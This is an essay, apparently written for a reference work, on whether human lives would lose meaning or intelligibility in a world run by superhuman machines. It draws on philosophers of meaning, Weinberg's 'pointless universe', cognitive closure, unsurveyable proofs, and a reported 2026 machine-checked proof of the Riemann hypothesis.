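# Would a world run by superhuman machine intelligence feel pointless or incomprehensible to the people living in it?

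## What exactly is the worry?

Superhuman machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human beings at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific discovery and government. No such system exists yet. Most writing about its dangers concerns catastrophes involving weapons, loss of control or human extinction. A smaller body of work concerns a world that avoids catastrophe, where people live in safety and comfort while machines do the discovering and governing better than people could. The worry is that human lives in such a world might no longer have a point, and that people might be unable to make sense of what went on around them.

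Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, list the loss of purpose under "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for what a person lives for. They worry that people could prosper but end up "existentially adrift" because AI makes better art, does better research and outperforms them at every task that used to give life meaning. The entry takes up one paragraph in a chapter of about ninety pages. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, also raises the problem of incomprehension. He supposes that AI may come to reason, create and improve itself at a level that people cannot match and increasingly cannot understand, until the gap resembles the one between people and mice, a comparison he takes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He then asks what role remains for human beings.

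The worry is easiest to see if everything else goes well. In this scenario, everyone has food, housing, medicine and free time. The machines work as their makers intended and make most discoveries and large decisions. Anyone who still objects to this world can't be objecting to poverty or danger. Some useful jobs may remain for people, so the scenario is milder than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a solved world, where technology and good government have dealt with every practical problem.

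In October 2026 the world is some distance from being run by superhuman machines, and much further from it in government than in research. AI systems have begun to outdo mathematicians at proving theorems, and they write software and do some research that needed specialists a few years ago. People still choose most of the research questions. Ministers and judges may use AI for drafting and analysis, but no country has handed its major decisions to a machine. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people at all tasks.

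### One astronomer, four complaints

Ruth is an imaginary fifty-year-old astronomer who has spent her working life studying the rotation of galaxies. In the scenario, she keeps her income, her office and as much telescope time as she likes. She is still unhappy, and what she says about it varies.

Sometimes the worry is that the universe has no purpose. Galaxies form and disperse for nobody's benefit, and nothing in physics suggests that anyone meant them to. An astronomer could have raised this worry a century ago, so it doesn't depend on machines running the world.

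Sometimes the worry is that people would be unable to understand new scientific discoveries. Suppose machines solve a problem that an astronomer has worked on, and every prediction they derive from the solution comes out right. When she asks for an explanation, she gets either thousands of pages written in concepts she cannot form, or a simple picture that she knows is wrong in the details.

She has the same difficulty with how the machines govern her. They have closed one hospital in her district, opened another and changed the rules on her pension. People are healthier and richer as a result. But the decisions depend on so many considerations that no official or journalist can tell her why the machines closed her town's hospital instead of the next town's.

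And nobody needs her work. A machine with a better instrument has already made any observation she might make, so astronomy would carry on as before if she stopped.

Any of these worries can be true while the others are false, though people who worry about advanced AI tend to treat them as one. If the machines were superb teachers, Ruth might follow every step of the new astronomy and still have nothing to add to it. If the observatories needed people to make repairs, her work would be useful, though she might have no idea what the data were for. Incomprehensible government also differs from incomprehensible science, because a decision about her hospital imposes something on her and a fact about galaxies doesn't. She may reasonably want to know whether the decision was fair. The purpose of the universe is a separate question too, since a colleague who believes that God made the galaxies for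 a reason could be just as baffled and superfluous as Ruth.

### What would be lost

The complaint about the universe concerns the *meaning of life*, which is the purpose or significance, if any, of the universe or of human existence as a whole. The other complaints concern *meaning in life*, which is whatever makes one person's life significant or worthwhile beyond being pleasant. The distinction is standard, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, and many philosophers hold that a person's life can be meaningful even if the universe and human existence as a whole are not. Some people, however, worry that if the universe as a whole lacks significance, their own lives must lack it too.

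The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports wide agreement among analytic philosophers that meaning in life comes in degrees, is good for its own sake, and differs from both happiness and moral rightness. The usual illustration of how it differs from happiness is Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which gives its user any pleasant experience she likes. Her life could be happy, yet very few philosophers would call it meaningful. So telling Ruth that she is comfortable doesn't answer her. Comfort without meaning doesn't require technology either. *The Experience of Meaning* (Kauppinen, 2021) opens with Countess Odintsova in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons*, who at 29 is rich, healthy and independent, and loves her comforts, but tells a visitor that she has little desire to live because she sees a long road ahead and no goal.

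What makes a life meaningful is much more contested. *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in Life*, a survey chapter, sorts the main theories by the role they give to caring. Subjectivists hold that caring about something in the right way is enough for it to give a person's life meaning. Objectivists hold that a thing can give her life meaning even if she does not care about it at all. Hybrid theories require both the caring and some value in the thing that does not depend on the caring.

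The best-known hybrid theory is the "fitting fulfillment" view, which the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) presents in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*. It holds that meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and engages with it in a positive way. Her main test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a stone up a hill for ever, only to see it roll down again each time. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods relenting and putting a substance into Sisyphus's veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor, a subjectivist, thought that this turned a wretched existence into a good one. An objectivist sees no gain in meaning, since the stone-rolling still achieves nothing. Wolf also thinks something is missing, and she alters the story so that, unknown to Sisyphus, his stone-rolling scares off vultures that would otherwise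 bring terror and disease to a nearby community. An objectivist who goes by results can now call his life meaningful, because his labour does real good. Wolf still would not call it meaningful, because Sisyphus cares nothing for the community, so what he loves is unconnected to what makes his activity valuable.

Wolf's demand for activity is the hardest part of her view for Ruth to meet. A person has to do more than recognise that something is valuable. They have to create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm it, and someone who reads summaries of what the machines have found may not be doing any of these. Wolf does not ask for world-class achievement, though. Philosophy, basketball and devotion to a single frail parent all pass her test, but a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace* fails it. Her theory does not settle whether Ruth is more like the philosopher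 or the copyist if she works out for herself something that the machines established long ago. Wolf says she has no procedure for telling which things have objective worth. She suggests only that useful activities are better candidates than useless ones, and that dull, mechanical ones are doubtful. The suggestion about usefulness counts against what Ruth does, but the basketball example suggests that usefulness can't be the only criterion.

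### Feeling that life is meaningful, and being right about it

*Felt meaning* is a person's sense that her life is meaningful, and that sense can be mistaken. Suppose Ruth spends ten contented years cataloguing faint galaxies, sure that the machines use her work, while the observatory's software deletes each file on arrival and sends her a note of thanks. Her life feels meaningful, but on an objective or hybrid theory a good part of it is less meaningful than she thinks. Even some subjectivists would agree, because they count the goals a person actually reaches, and Ruth has not reached hers.

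People can also wrongly believe that their work has no value. If Ruth had worked a generation earlier, she might have loved the work, lost faith in it, and died believing her catalogue was worthless. Astronomers might then have found that it contained the only early record of a star that later exploded. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with the reception of Van Gogh's paintings, which seems to have added meaning to his life after he died.

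Psychologists mostly study felt meaning, not the other kind. In *The Science of Meaning in Life*, a review of that research, King and Hicks (2021) say explicitly that they are discussing a subjective state. They describe experiments in which listening to happy music or reading newspaper comic strips raised people's ratings of how meaningful their lives were. Presumably the music and comics didn't make anyone's life more significant. So if people in a machine-run world told pollsters that their lives felt full of meaning, that would be good news about their state of mind. But neither high nor low ratings would show whether Ruth was right.

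Psychologists generally divide felt meaning into coherence, purpose and mattering. *Coherence* is the sense that one's life and world make sense. *Purpose* is having aims that direct what one does. *Mattering*, which many authors call significance, is making a difference, or being of value, to someone or something beyond oneself. King and Hicks give sample questionnaire items, such as "I can make sense of the things that happen in my life" for coherence and "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters" for mattering. Definitions of mattering differ, and the difference affects Ruth. King and Hicks describe it as the belief that one's existence will have a lasting impact on the world, which she has good reason to give up. Martela and Steger, in *The three meanings of meaning in life*, define it as a sense of life's inherent value and of having a life worth living,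 which she could keep even if she affected nothing outside her own house.

People can understand what is happening around them without experiencing their lives as meaningful. Kauppinen gives the example of sitting on a couch watching a reality show. He understands everything on the screen and why someone in his culture would relax like this, but that doesn't make him experience his life as meaningful. He also retells, from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, what happened to the Crow, a nation of nomadic hunters and warriors in North America, when the buffalo disappeared and they had to live on a reservation. A man could no longer be either brave or a coward. Everyone knew what had caused the change, but their own conduct stopped making sense to them because the way of life that had given it a point was gone.

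Coherence in this sense is a feeling, but *understanding* something requires grasping why it is so, not just knowing that it is. If a machine with a perfect record predicts that a certain star will flare next Thursday, Ruth can know that it will. If she understood why, she could also say what would have happened had the star been heavier, and she might notice a mistake in the forecast. A trusting listener can easily learn facts from a reliable source, but she has to do some of the thinking herself to understand them. People in a world full of accurate machines could therefore know far more than people do now while understanding a smaller share of what they know.

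### The argument

Put as an argument, the worry about machines runs like this:

1. Machines will understand more of the world, and run more of it, than people can.
2. People will be unable to follow what the machines know and decide, or will have nothing to add to it.
3. Meaning in life requires making sense of one's world or contributing to it.
4. So people's lives will lose their meaning.

The argument is not valid as it stands. If either making sense of the world or contributing to it is enough for meaning, a person who loses one may still have the other. The Ruth who repairs telescopes without understanding the data still contributes, and the Ruth with the superb teachers still understands. A defender could reply that people will lose both, or that meaning requires both, but each is a stronger claim that needs its own support. It seems better to treat the worry as two arguments, one about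 intelligibility and one about contribution.

The argument about intelligibility depends on the premise that nobody can live a meaningful life in a world she cannot make sense of. Kauppinen's distinctions give some reason to doubt it. He grants that if the world made no sense to someone at all, her life probably wouldn't either, but he insists that the two are different. On his account, for her life to make sense, she has to see her activities as serving something worthwhile, and that doesn't obviously require understanding galaxies. People raised children and buried their dead with some sense of what they were doing long before anyone knew what caused disease. Incomprehensible government seems more threatening than incomprehensible science because it affects the plans by which a person makes sense of her own life.

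The argument about contribution assumes that a meaningful life must add something to the world. Kauppinen's account supports the worry. He holds that for Ruth to feel her life is significant, she must think it matters that *she* is doing the thing and not someone else. He allows in a note that plain, uncreative work can also feel significant when somebody has to do it. Neither description fits work that a machine has already done better. Acts like those Wolf begins with, such as visiting a brother in hospital, might still feel significant. A machine may be a better nurse than Ruth and better company too, but if her brother wants his sister, the machine cannot take her place.

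Stewart disputes the second premise on different grounds. He concedes that AI may surpass people on almost every measure, but argues that people will still have something essential to offer, because a central nervous system lets them feel pain and love and so understand what their actions do to others. He concludes that only people are fit to lead. His argument depends on the claim that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate such a system, which is a large claim to accept without proof. It also does not quite address Ruth's question, because even if people are uniquely fit to make the large decisions, they do not make them in her world.

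The conclusion is also ambiguous, since "lose their meaning" could mean that lives stop feeling meaningful or that they stop being meaningful. Psychological evidence bears directly on the first claim. Assessing the second also requires a view about what meaning is, and a subjectivist, an objectivist and Wolf may judge the same life in an automated world differently.

Ruth's complaint about the universe belongs to a different argument, which holds that human lives have no meaning because they would have to serve a purpose from beyond them, and nature has no purpose. This argument doesn't depend on what machines can do or whether people can follow them, so it doesn't need premise 2. The physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the universe seems more pointless the more comprehensible it seems belongs with this argument. It is nearly the reverse of the fear about machines, which is that people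 will no longer be able to comprehend the universe. The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that purpose has to come from beyond human lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates an extreme version, on which no life has any meaning without God or a soul, from a moderate one, on which lives without them can have some meaning but not the greatest kind. On the moderate version, a purposeless universe limits how much meaning Ruth's life can have, just as it did for astronomers before her.

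## Does a better understood universe seem more pointless?

Steven Weinberg wrote that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless" near the end of *The First Three Minutes* (Weinberg, 1977), a popular book about the Big Bang. He was writing on a plane over Wyoming at sunset, and found it hard to take in that this comfortable scene belonged to a universe mostly hostile to life. He thought people could hardly resist believing that they were part of the plan from the start, and that human life was more than the farcical result of a chain of accidents. He made the remark just after predicting that the universe faced extinction in endless cold or intolerable heat.

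People usually quote the sentence alone, but Weinberg immediately added that if the results of research bring no comfort, the research itself brings some. People build telescopes, satellites and accelerators, and sit at their desks for hours working out what the data mean. He counted this effort among the very few things that lift human life "a little above the level of farce" and give it "some of the grace of tragedy". He didn't explain the contrast, but presumably he meant that a tragic hero may at least come to understand what is happening to him, while the characters in a farce stumble from one accident to the next.

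Machines that do the discovering would affect the hope and the consolation differently. They couldn't take away the hope of finding a purpose in nature from someone who had already given it up, and with better physics they might even find a purpose that Weinberg missed. The consolation is more at risk because it depends on people doing the work. In the world of Ruth, the imaginary astronomer, machines build the instruments and interpret the data. If she shared Weinberg's outlook, she would still see the universe as bleak but would lose much of what made up for it. She could still study galaxies for her own satisfaction, but whether that would console her depends on what made discovery valuable.

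It also depends on which version of the consolation she accepts. In the 1977 paragraph Weinberg mentions only research. Years later, in an interview on PBS's *Steven Weinberg*, he remembered the paragraph as saying that people can give the universe a point by loving each other, discovering things about nature and creating works of art. In a 2006 conversation included in Closer To Truth's *Meaning/Purpose*, he said that discovery gives a point to "some of our lives". The longer list is much safer from machines, because they can do Ruth's research without stopping her from loving anyone. The 1977 consolation was always mainly for scientists, since most people never discover a law of nature. Others could share in it only by taking pride in what human beings had worked out, which would be harder if human beings stopped making discoveries.

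### Has physics shown that nature has no purpose?

Weinberg's sentence describes how the universe seems, but it is easy to hear an argument in it:

1. The better people understand nature, the less sign of purpose they find in it.
2. If nature had a purpose, understanding nature would reveal it.
3. So nature has no purpose.
4. A human life has a point only if nature has a purpose.
5. So human lives are pointless.

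Weinberg accepted the first premise and, in his later remarks, neither of the others.

The first premise is historically fair. Isaac Newton thought that the solar system could only have come from an intelligent and powerful being. A century later, according to a famous story, the astronomer Laplace told Napoleon that he had no need of that hypothesis, and Darwin then explained the apparent design of living things without a designer. Weinberg told PBS that many people had hoped to find a grand plan in nature with human beings in a starring role, but had found impersonal laws instead. *Cosmic Questions*, a review in First Things of his later book *Dreams of a Final Theory*, quotes him as saying that it would be wonderful to find a concerned creator's plan in the laws of nature, and that it saddened him to doubt that anyone would.

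It is doubtful that finding no purpose in the universe shows that there is none. In *Dreams of a Final Theory*, Weinberg explained that he had meant that the universe itself "suggests no point", not that science teaches that it is pointless. Theopolis Institute's *Steven Weinberg Destroyed My Faith* suggests that this may be a distinction without a real difference. But Weinberg made it again in a 2009 interview, which appears in Scientific American's *Learning to Live in Steven Weinberg's Pointless Universe*. He said that science can't show that there is no point, only that it has failed to find one.

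There is a real difference, and its size depends on how likely physicists were to find a purpose if one existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that nature has a purpose. If she also thinks physicists would by now have had an 80% chance of finding it, their failure should lower her estimate to about 17%. If she thinks they had only a 5% chance, her estimate should fall to about 49%. So Weinberg's evidence counts heavily against a plan that would be visible in the laws of nature, such as one that put the Earth at the centre of things or required regular miracles. It is only weak evidence against a purpose that leaves no trace in those laws. Similarly, analysing the ink of a letter wouldn't show why someone wrote it, so a chemist's failure to find the reason that way is no sign that the letter had no purpose.

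Weinberg came close to this point himself. Science Musings' *Is it pointless to ask if the universe is pointless?* describes a later gathering of cosmologists where he said that his sentence hadn't come out exactly as he wanted. He added that anyone who calls things pointless has to explain what point they were looking for.

He also thought that even a successful physics would not explain everything. Physicists may one day find a final theory that accounts for every force and particle, but people will still ask why that theory is true and not another. Logic alone can't settle this, he told PBS, because any graduate student can invent consistent laws that describe some other universe. He didn't think bringing in God would end the questions either, since one can ask why there is such a God. If he was right, even perfect physics would leave a question unanswered, and so would not show that the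 universe has no purpose.

### Would lives be pointless without one?

Part of the bleakness in Weinberg's passage comes from his forecast that everything will end in cold or heat. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained in *Time Without End* (1979) that Weinberg took 150 pages to describe the universe's first three minutes and then dismissed the whole future in five. Dyson set out to calculate whether life could last for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling.

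Dyson proposed that living things could slow down as their surroundings cooled. He assumed that a colder creature would think more slowly, in proportion to its temperature, but that its energy use would fall faster, in proportion to the square of its temperature, so each thought would take less energy. However, a very cold creature can't radiate its waste heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate for a growing share of the time while its radiator kept shedding heat. In his example, total experience grows without limit, as the fourth root of time, while power use falls fast enough to keep the total energy finite. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

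Dyson described his arguments as rough. He had no design for a creature that could live this way, and he assumed that protons never decay. A more serious problem is that his model has the expansion of the universe slowing down, but astronomers found in the late 1990s that it is speeding up. In a universe like that, distant galaxies pass out of reach and temperatures can't keep falling towards zero, so his calculation probably doesn't describe the real future.

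Even a correct calculation would not have shown that the laws of physics have a purpose. Dyson claimed that life might shape the universe to purposes of its own, and that there would always be new things to discover, much as the logician Kurt Gödel had shown that no finite set of axioms captures all of mathematics. That suggests the consolation Weinberg found in research would never run out, though people may not be the ones who enjoy it. In a later book, quoted in *Freeman Dyson's Disturbing Scientific Theology* (Horgan, 2024), Dyson imagined mind growing "beyond the scale of our comprehension" and said that people might grow with it or be left behind.

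Suppose instead that everything does end in the cold. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971) argues in *The Absurd* that this would not make present lives pointless. If nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's actions will have stopped mattering. He adds that if a life of seventy years is absurd, one that lasted for ever would be infinitely absurd, and that people would be no less absurd if they were big enough to fill the universe. So Dyson's endless future might give people more of whatever makes life worthwhile, but it couldn't give life a point if there wasn't one already.

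Nagel answers the demand for a purpose beyond human life by arguing that reasons have to stop somewhere. A person takes an aspirin because her head hurts, and stops a child from touching a hot stove because the child would get burned. Neither act needs a further purpose to have a point. If every reason needed another one outside it, nature's purpose would need one too, and the chain would never end. This seems a strong reply, though a religious critic could say that God's purpose is a proper place to stop and a headache isn't. The critic would then have to explain why, and Nagel has already argued that greater size or duration isn't enough.

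Nagel does think life is absurd, though. He says an everyday situation is absurd when someone's aim clashes conspicuously with reality, as when a man declares his love over the telephone to a recorded announcement. Life as a whole is absurd because of a clash inside each person. People can't live without taking some things seriously, such as their work, their health or how they look. But they can also step back and see those concerns from outside, as if watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand, and then everything they care about looks arbitrary. They can't settle this doubt, but they go on caring anyway. A mouse escapes absurdity only because it can't step back and notice that it is a mouse. Nagel thinks people who talk of tiny planets and vast stretches of time are picturing this step back.

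A reader can accept Nagel's account of the backward step without accepting his conclusion. A mother may be able to doubt whether her daughter's health matters, but her ability to doubt it isn't evidence that it doesn't matter. Nagel compares the sense of absurdity to philosophical scepticism, in which someone finds she can't prove she isn't dreaming and goes on trusting her senses. He doesn't recommend despair in either case. He thinks people should live with some irony, and he finds the defiance that Albert Camus recommended romantic and slightly self-pitying.

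Nagel's everyday kind of absurdity fits Ruth's working life rather well. One of his examples is a person who gives a complicated speech in support of a motion that has already passed. Ruth does much the same if she spends a month measuring a galaxy that a machine measured better last year. But he says that people can usually imagine a way out of an everyday absurdity, by changing their aims, changing the facts or leaving. Ruth could stop hoping to be first and measure galaxies because she likes doing it. The absurdity Nagel finds in life as a whole has no such way out, and Ruth would face it even if she were a better astronomer than any person or machine.

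The physicist Max Tegmark told Big Think that people shouldn't expect the universe to give them meaning, because conscious beings give meaning to the universe. For most of its history the universe was just stuff moving around. Then some of that stuff became brains, and now there is someone to find the galaxies beautiful. He says the universe will go back to being "a giant waste of space" if people misuse technology and all life dies out.

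Tegmark's claim is too quick as it stands, because being conscious of something isn't enough to give it a point. A bored man looking at a wall doesn't make the wall significant. The claim is more plausible if it means that nothing matters in a universe without conscious beings for it to matter to. Consciousness would then be necessary for anything to have a point, though the claim would leave open what else is needed. It would also give people an odd kind of importance in a world run by machines. If the machines felt nothing, only people and animals would keep their universe from being a waste of space, however little they contributed to running it. If the machines were conscious, people and animals would no longer be the only ones to whom things could matter.

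### How much of what matters would still be human?

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, offers a way to assess how the presence of superhuman machines would affect human importance. He separates a thing's value from its significance. Pain is bad because of what it is like, and equally bad in a tiny universe and an infinite one. Significance depends on what else is in view. To be significant, a thing must have or produce enough value to make a difference and deserve attention. A stain on a suit deserves attention on an ordinary morning but not at the scene of a terrible accident, though the stain is the same. Cosmic significance is significance when everything is in view.

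Kahane argues that the emptiness of the universe may be a reason to think people are important. People can seem insignificant on that scale, just as a tragedy that fills a local newspaper may not get a word in a national history, but a history of everything would contain surprisingly little. As far as anyone knows, nearly all of the universe is empty space, gas and rock, with nothing in it that matters for its own sake. If there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth may be the only thing of value anywhere. People would then have immense cosmic significance, on the widely held view that they have a special value among living things. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, points out that this does not conflict with what Nagel says about size, because Kahane is comparing people with other things of value and not with the amount of space.

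On Kahane's account, other minds would threaten human significance. He is thinking of aliens and, for a different reason, God. If the universe contains many civilisations, he says, human significance is massively diluted, and it is worse still if the greatest human achievements pale beside those of more advanced beings. He doesn't discuss machines, but the same reasoning applies to them. People could lose their central place in the universe by building other minds themselves, without discovering any in outer space.

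In a crude calculation that leaves animals aside and assumes nothing else in the universe has value, human beings now have all the value there is. If conscious machines came to have 999 times as much value as humanity, either because there were so many of them or because each was worth more, the human share would fall to one part in a thousand. It would fall further if value depended on intelligence. Many philosophers say that people matter more than mice because people can reason, and it would be awkward for them to drop that principle if machines reasoned better than people.

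If the machines weren't conscious and had no value of their own, people would keep their whole share of what matters for its own sake. They would still lose some significance, because Kahane also counts the value a thing brings about. In Ruth's world the machines decide which diseases to cure and which hospitals to close, so their decisions would account for most of the difference between a good century and a bad one. But people would get some of the credit for having built them. If conscious machines one day filled the galaxy with valuable lives, building the first of them might be the most significant thing human beings ever did, though that would be little help to anyone born afterwards.

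There are reasons not to be too upset by this. A smaller share doesn't mean less value. If Ruth enjoys an evening with her brother, that evening is as good as it was before the machines arrived, even if it is now a smaller fraction of everything good. In Kahane's view, she was already insignificant as one person among more than eight billion. If she could live with less than an eight-billionth of humanity's share, it is hard to see why she couldn't live with a thousandth of that.

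The loss would fall mainly on people's pride in the species, and Kahane has some sympathy for that. He admits there is something megalomaniac about wanting grand cosmic significance, but thinks most people only want not to be insignificant. There is a practical loss too. If people are the only intelligent life in the universe, nothing could easily replace them, and Kahane thinks this gives human survival a cosmic urgency. With other good minds around, human extinction would still be terrible for the people who died, but it would no longer end intelligence in the universe.

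### Three things the machines might report

Suppose Ruth's machines finish physics and find no purpose in nature. That would be better evidence than Weinberg had, since a better search is more likely to find a purpose if there is one. But it would still be weak evidence against purposes that leave no trace in physical law. If Nagel is right, people would also have just as much reason to treat headaches and look after children. Ruth might be sad, as Weinberg was. He told an interviewer, in The Marginalian's *The Unity of the Universe*, that people had once thought of themselves as characters in a grand story and now found that they had to improvise, and that he felt this as a loss.

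The machines might instead find a purpose that people could understand but wouldn't welcome. Nagel imagines people learning that other creatures had bred the human race for food. Human lives would then serve a purpose, but nobody would feel that this gave them meaning. A better candidate is an idea of Dyson's, described by Horgan, that the laws of nature make the universe as interesting as possible. Dyson called it a poetic fancy and didn't claim that anyone had designed the laws for that purpose, but suppose the machines showed that someone had. Ruth could now say what her life was for. This would explain some of her troubles, since Dyson thought that a maximally interesting universe would contain plagues, ice ages and computers. But she could also ask why being interesting was worth all that suffering, and the purpose would add meaning to her life only if she found it worth serving. Even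 then, the machines might serve it much better than she could.

Or the machines might find a purpose that no human could understand. They tell Ruth that her life contributes to it, and she has good reason to believe them because they have never been wrong. Nagel thinks a larger purpose has to come back to something people can understand, "or it will not even appear to give us what we are seeking". An objectivist about meaning might disagree and say that her life, like that of Sisyphus with his vultures, is more meaningful than she can tell. Wolf would probably side with Nagel, because the purpose would be unconnected to anything Ruth loved. Ruth could decide to love the purpose on trust, much as some religious believers love a God whose plans they don't claim to understand. But believers usually think they know something about God's character, such as that he is good. Ruth would need to know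 at least that much about the purpose, and it isn't obvious that the machines could explain even that in terms she could understand.

Weinberg wondered, in the interview in The Marginalian, whether human brains are powerful enough to understand ever more comprehensive laws of physics. After all, he said, nobody can train a dog to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

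## Could machines know things that no human can understand?

A dog can't solve the Schrödinger equation, even though it fits on one line, because the dog lacks concepts such as number and rate of change, and no amount of training will supply them. Some truths may be beyond people in the same way. This limit is called *cognitive closure*, the inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts that some truth requires.

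More ordinary obstacles can also keep people from understanding what a machine knows. An explanation might use only familiar concepts but be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Or machines might produce readable explanations so quickly that most go unread. More time, more readers or a better summary would help with both problems but wouldn't supply a missing concept, so only cognitive closure is a barrier in principle. Ruth might not be able to tell which of the three she was facing, because in each case she would see a machine whose predictions came true for reasons she couldn't give.

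### Missing concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He argues that minds are products of biology, with strengths and blind spots. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, and a person can grasp some things that a monkey can't, but it would be surprising if people were the first animals with no blind spots. His main example is consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains why brain activity comes with experience, but that people will never grasp it. People know their experiences through introspection, which doesn't show them their brains, and they study brains by observation, which doesn't reveal experiences even with the best instruments. McGinn thinks people build new concepts from these two sources, and that neither leads to the concept that would connect brain activity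 to experience.

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar line in the 1970s between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, he says, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. He also argues that any real ability brings limits with it. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Likewise, scientists can form a good theory from little evidence only because the human mind favours some kinds of theory, and that bias presumably puts other theories out of reach.

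The physicist David Deutsch rejects all of this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument starts from the fact that a laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that thinking is a physical process and that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. He concludes that a person with enough time, paper and computing power could do whatever a superhuman mind does when it understands something. Such a mind might be much faster and remember much more, but it couldn't have a kind of explanation that people couldn't understand. He adds that believing in things people could never understand is much like believing in the supernatural.

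The step from computing to understanding is doubtful. Suppose Ruth had the program of a machine that understood galaxies, and worked through its instructions with a pencil for a very long time. She would get the machine's answers, but she might have no idea what they were about. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Deutsch could reply that Ruth can study the program until she finds the explanation in it. But that assumes she can form the concepts she needs, which McGinn and Chomsky doubt.

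McGinn and Chomsky's comparison with animals also has a weakness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, while people can at least ask about consciousness. People also have ways to get past their natural limits, which rats lack. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space, but students learn to reason about it by writing down definitions and working out what follows. Neither side has proved its case. McGinn and Chomsky have made it plausible that human minds have limits, but they haven't shown that machines will discover anything beyond those limits.

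It would be hard to show that no human could understand a particular discovery, because even if every attempt to teach it failed, the teachers might just be bad. Successful teaching is easier to recognise, and it would show that people can understand at least that discovery. The best places to look for it are mathematics and board games, where machines have already found things that people didn't know.

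### Proofs nobody can read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them. The checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time and were too long for anyone to do by hand.

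In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko said that proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a person could follow them from beginning to end. Nobody could survey all of Appel and Haken's proof, so believing the theorem meant trusting that a machine had worked properly, much as a physicist trusts a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now rested partly on experiment. He imagined a group of Martian mathematicians, including a genius called Simon. Simon at first proves his theorems in the usual way, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write out and says he has checked them himself. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

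Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that this confuses what a proof is with how people check it. A chain of valid steps is a proof whether or not anyone can read it all, and a computer is one more means of checking. That seems right, so an unsurveyable proof can still give people knowledge. Understanding is a separate matter. The main idea behind Appel and Haken's proof is simple. Every map must contain at least one of their arrangements, but the smallest map needing five colours couldn't contain any of them, so there is no such map. A student can understand that while leaving the computer to check the cases. People can also check every line of a short proof without seeing why it works.

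The length of a proof also depends on the concepts a mathematician has. For example, if two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, where each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Proving this by trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but thinking about colour gives a short proof. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

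Stronger axioms can shorten proofs even more. In 1936, the logician Kurt Gödel stated his *speed-up theorem*, which holds that moving to a suitable stronger system can shorten some proofs by any amount. The theorem covers any rule a computer could follow to turn a number into a bigger one, such as squaring it or writing that many zeros after a 1. For each rule, there is a statement provable in both systems whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the number the rule gives when applied to the length of its proof in the stronger one.

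One example is a sentence stating that the weaker system has no proof of that very sentence with fewer than a googol symbols (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). If the system had such a proof, the sentence would be false, and the system could show this by producing the proof. It would then prove both the sentence and its denial, which a consistent system can't do, so the sentence is true. A system with an extra axiom stating that the weaker one is consistent can turn this argument into a fairly short proof. The weaker system can also prove the sentence, by checking that no text of fewer than a googol symbols is a proof of it, but because the sentence is true, that proof has at least a googol symbols.

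So a proof may be unreadable only because nobody has yet found the right concept or axiom. But one may not exist, and a new axiom helps only people who have reason to believe it. Whichever system mathematicians choose, even the shortest proofs of some short statements will be enormous. If a statement's length set a computable limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could check whether any statement has a proof by searching up to that limit, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no such test exists. Some of these enormous proofs would be too long for people but not for machines, and others would be too long for both.

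### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a machine-checked proof that nobody had read settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a claim about where a function called the zeta function equals zero, and it concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula estimates about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error stays small however far one counts, at roughly the square root of the number reached.

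On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it, about a larger family of functions. He published no proof in ordinary mathematical language, only code in Lean, a programming language for *formal verification*, in which a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

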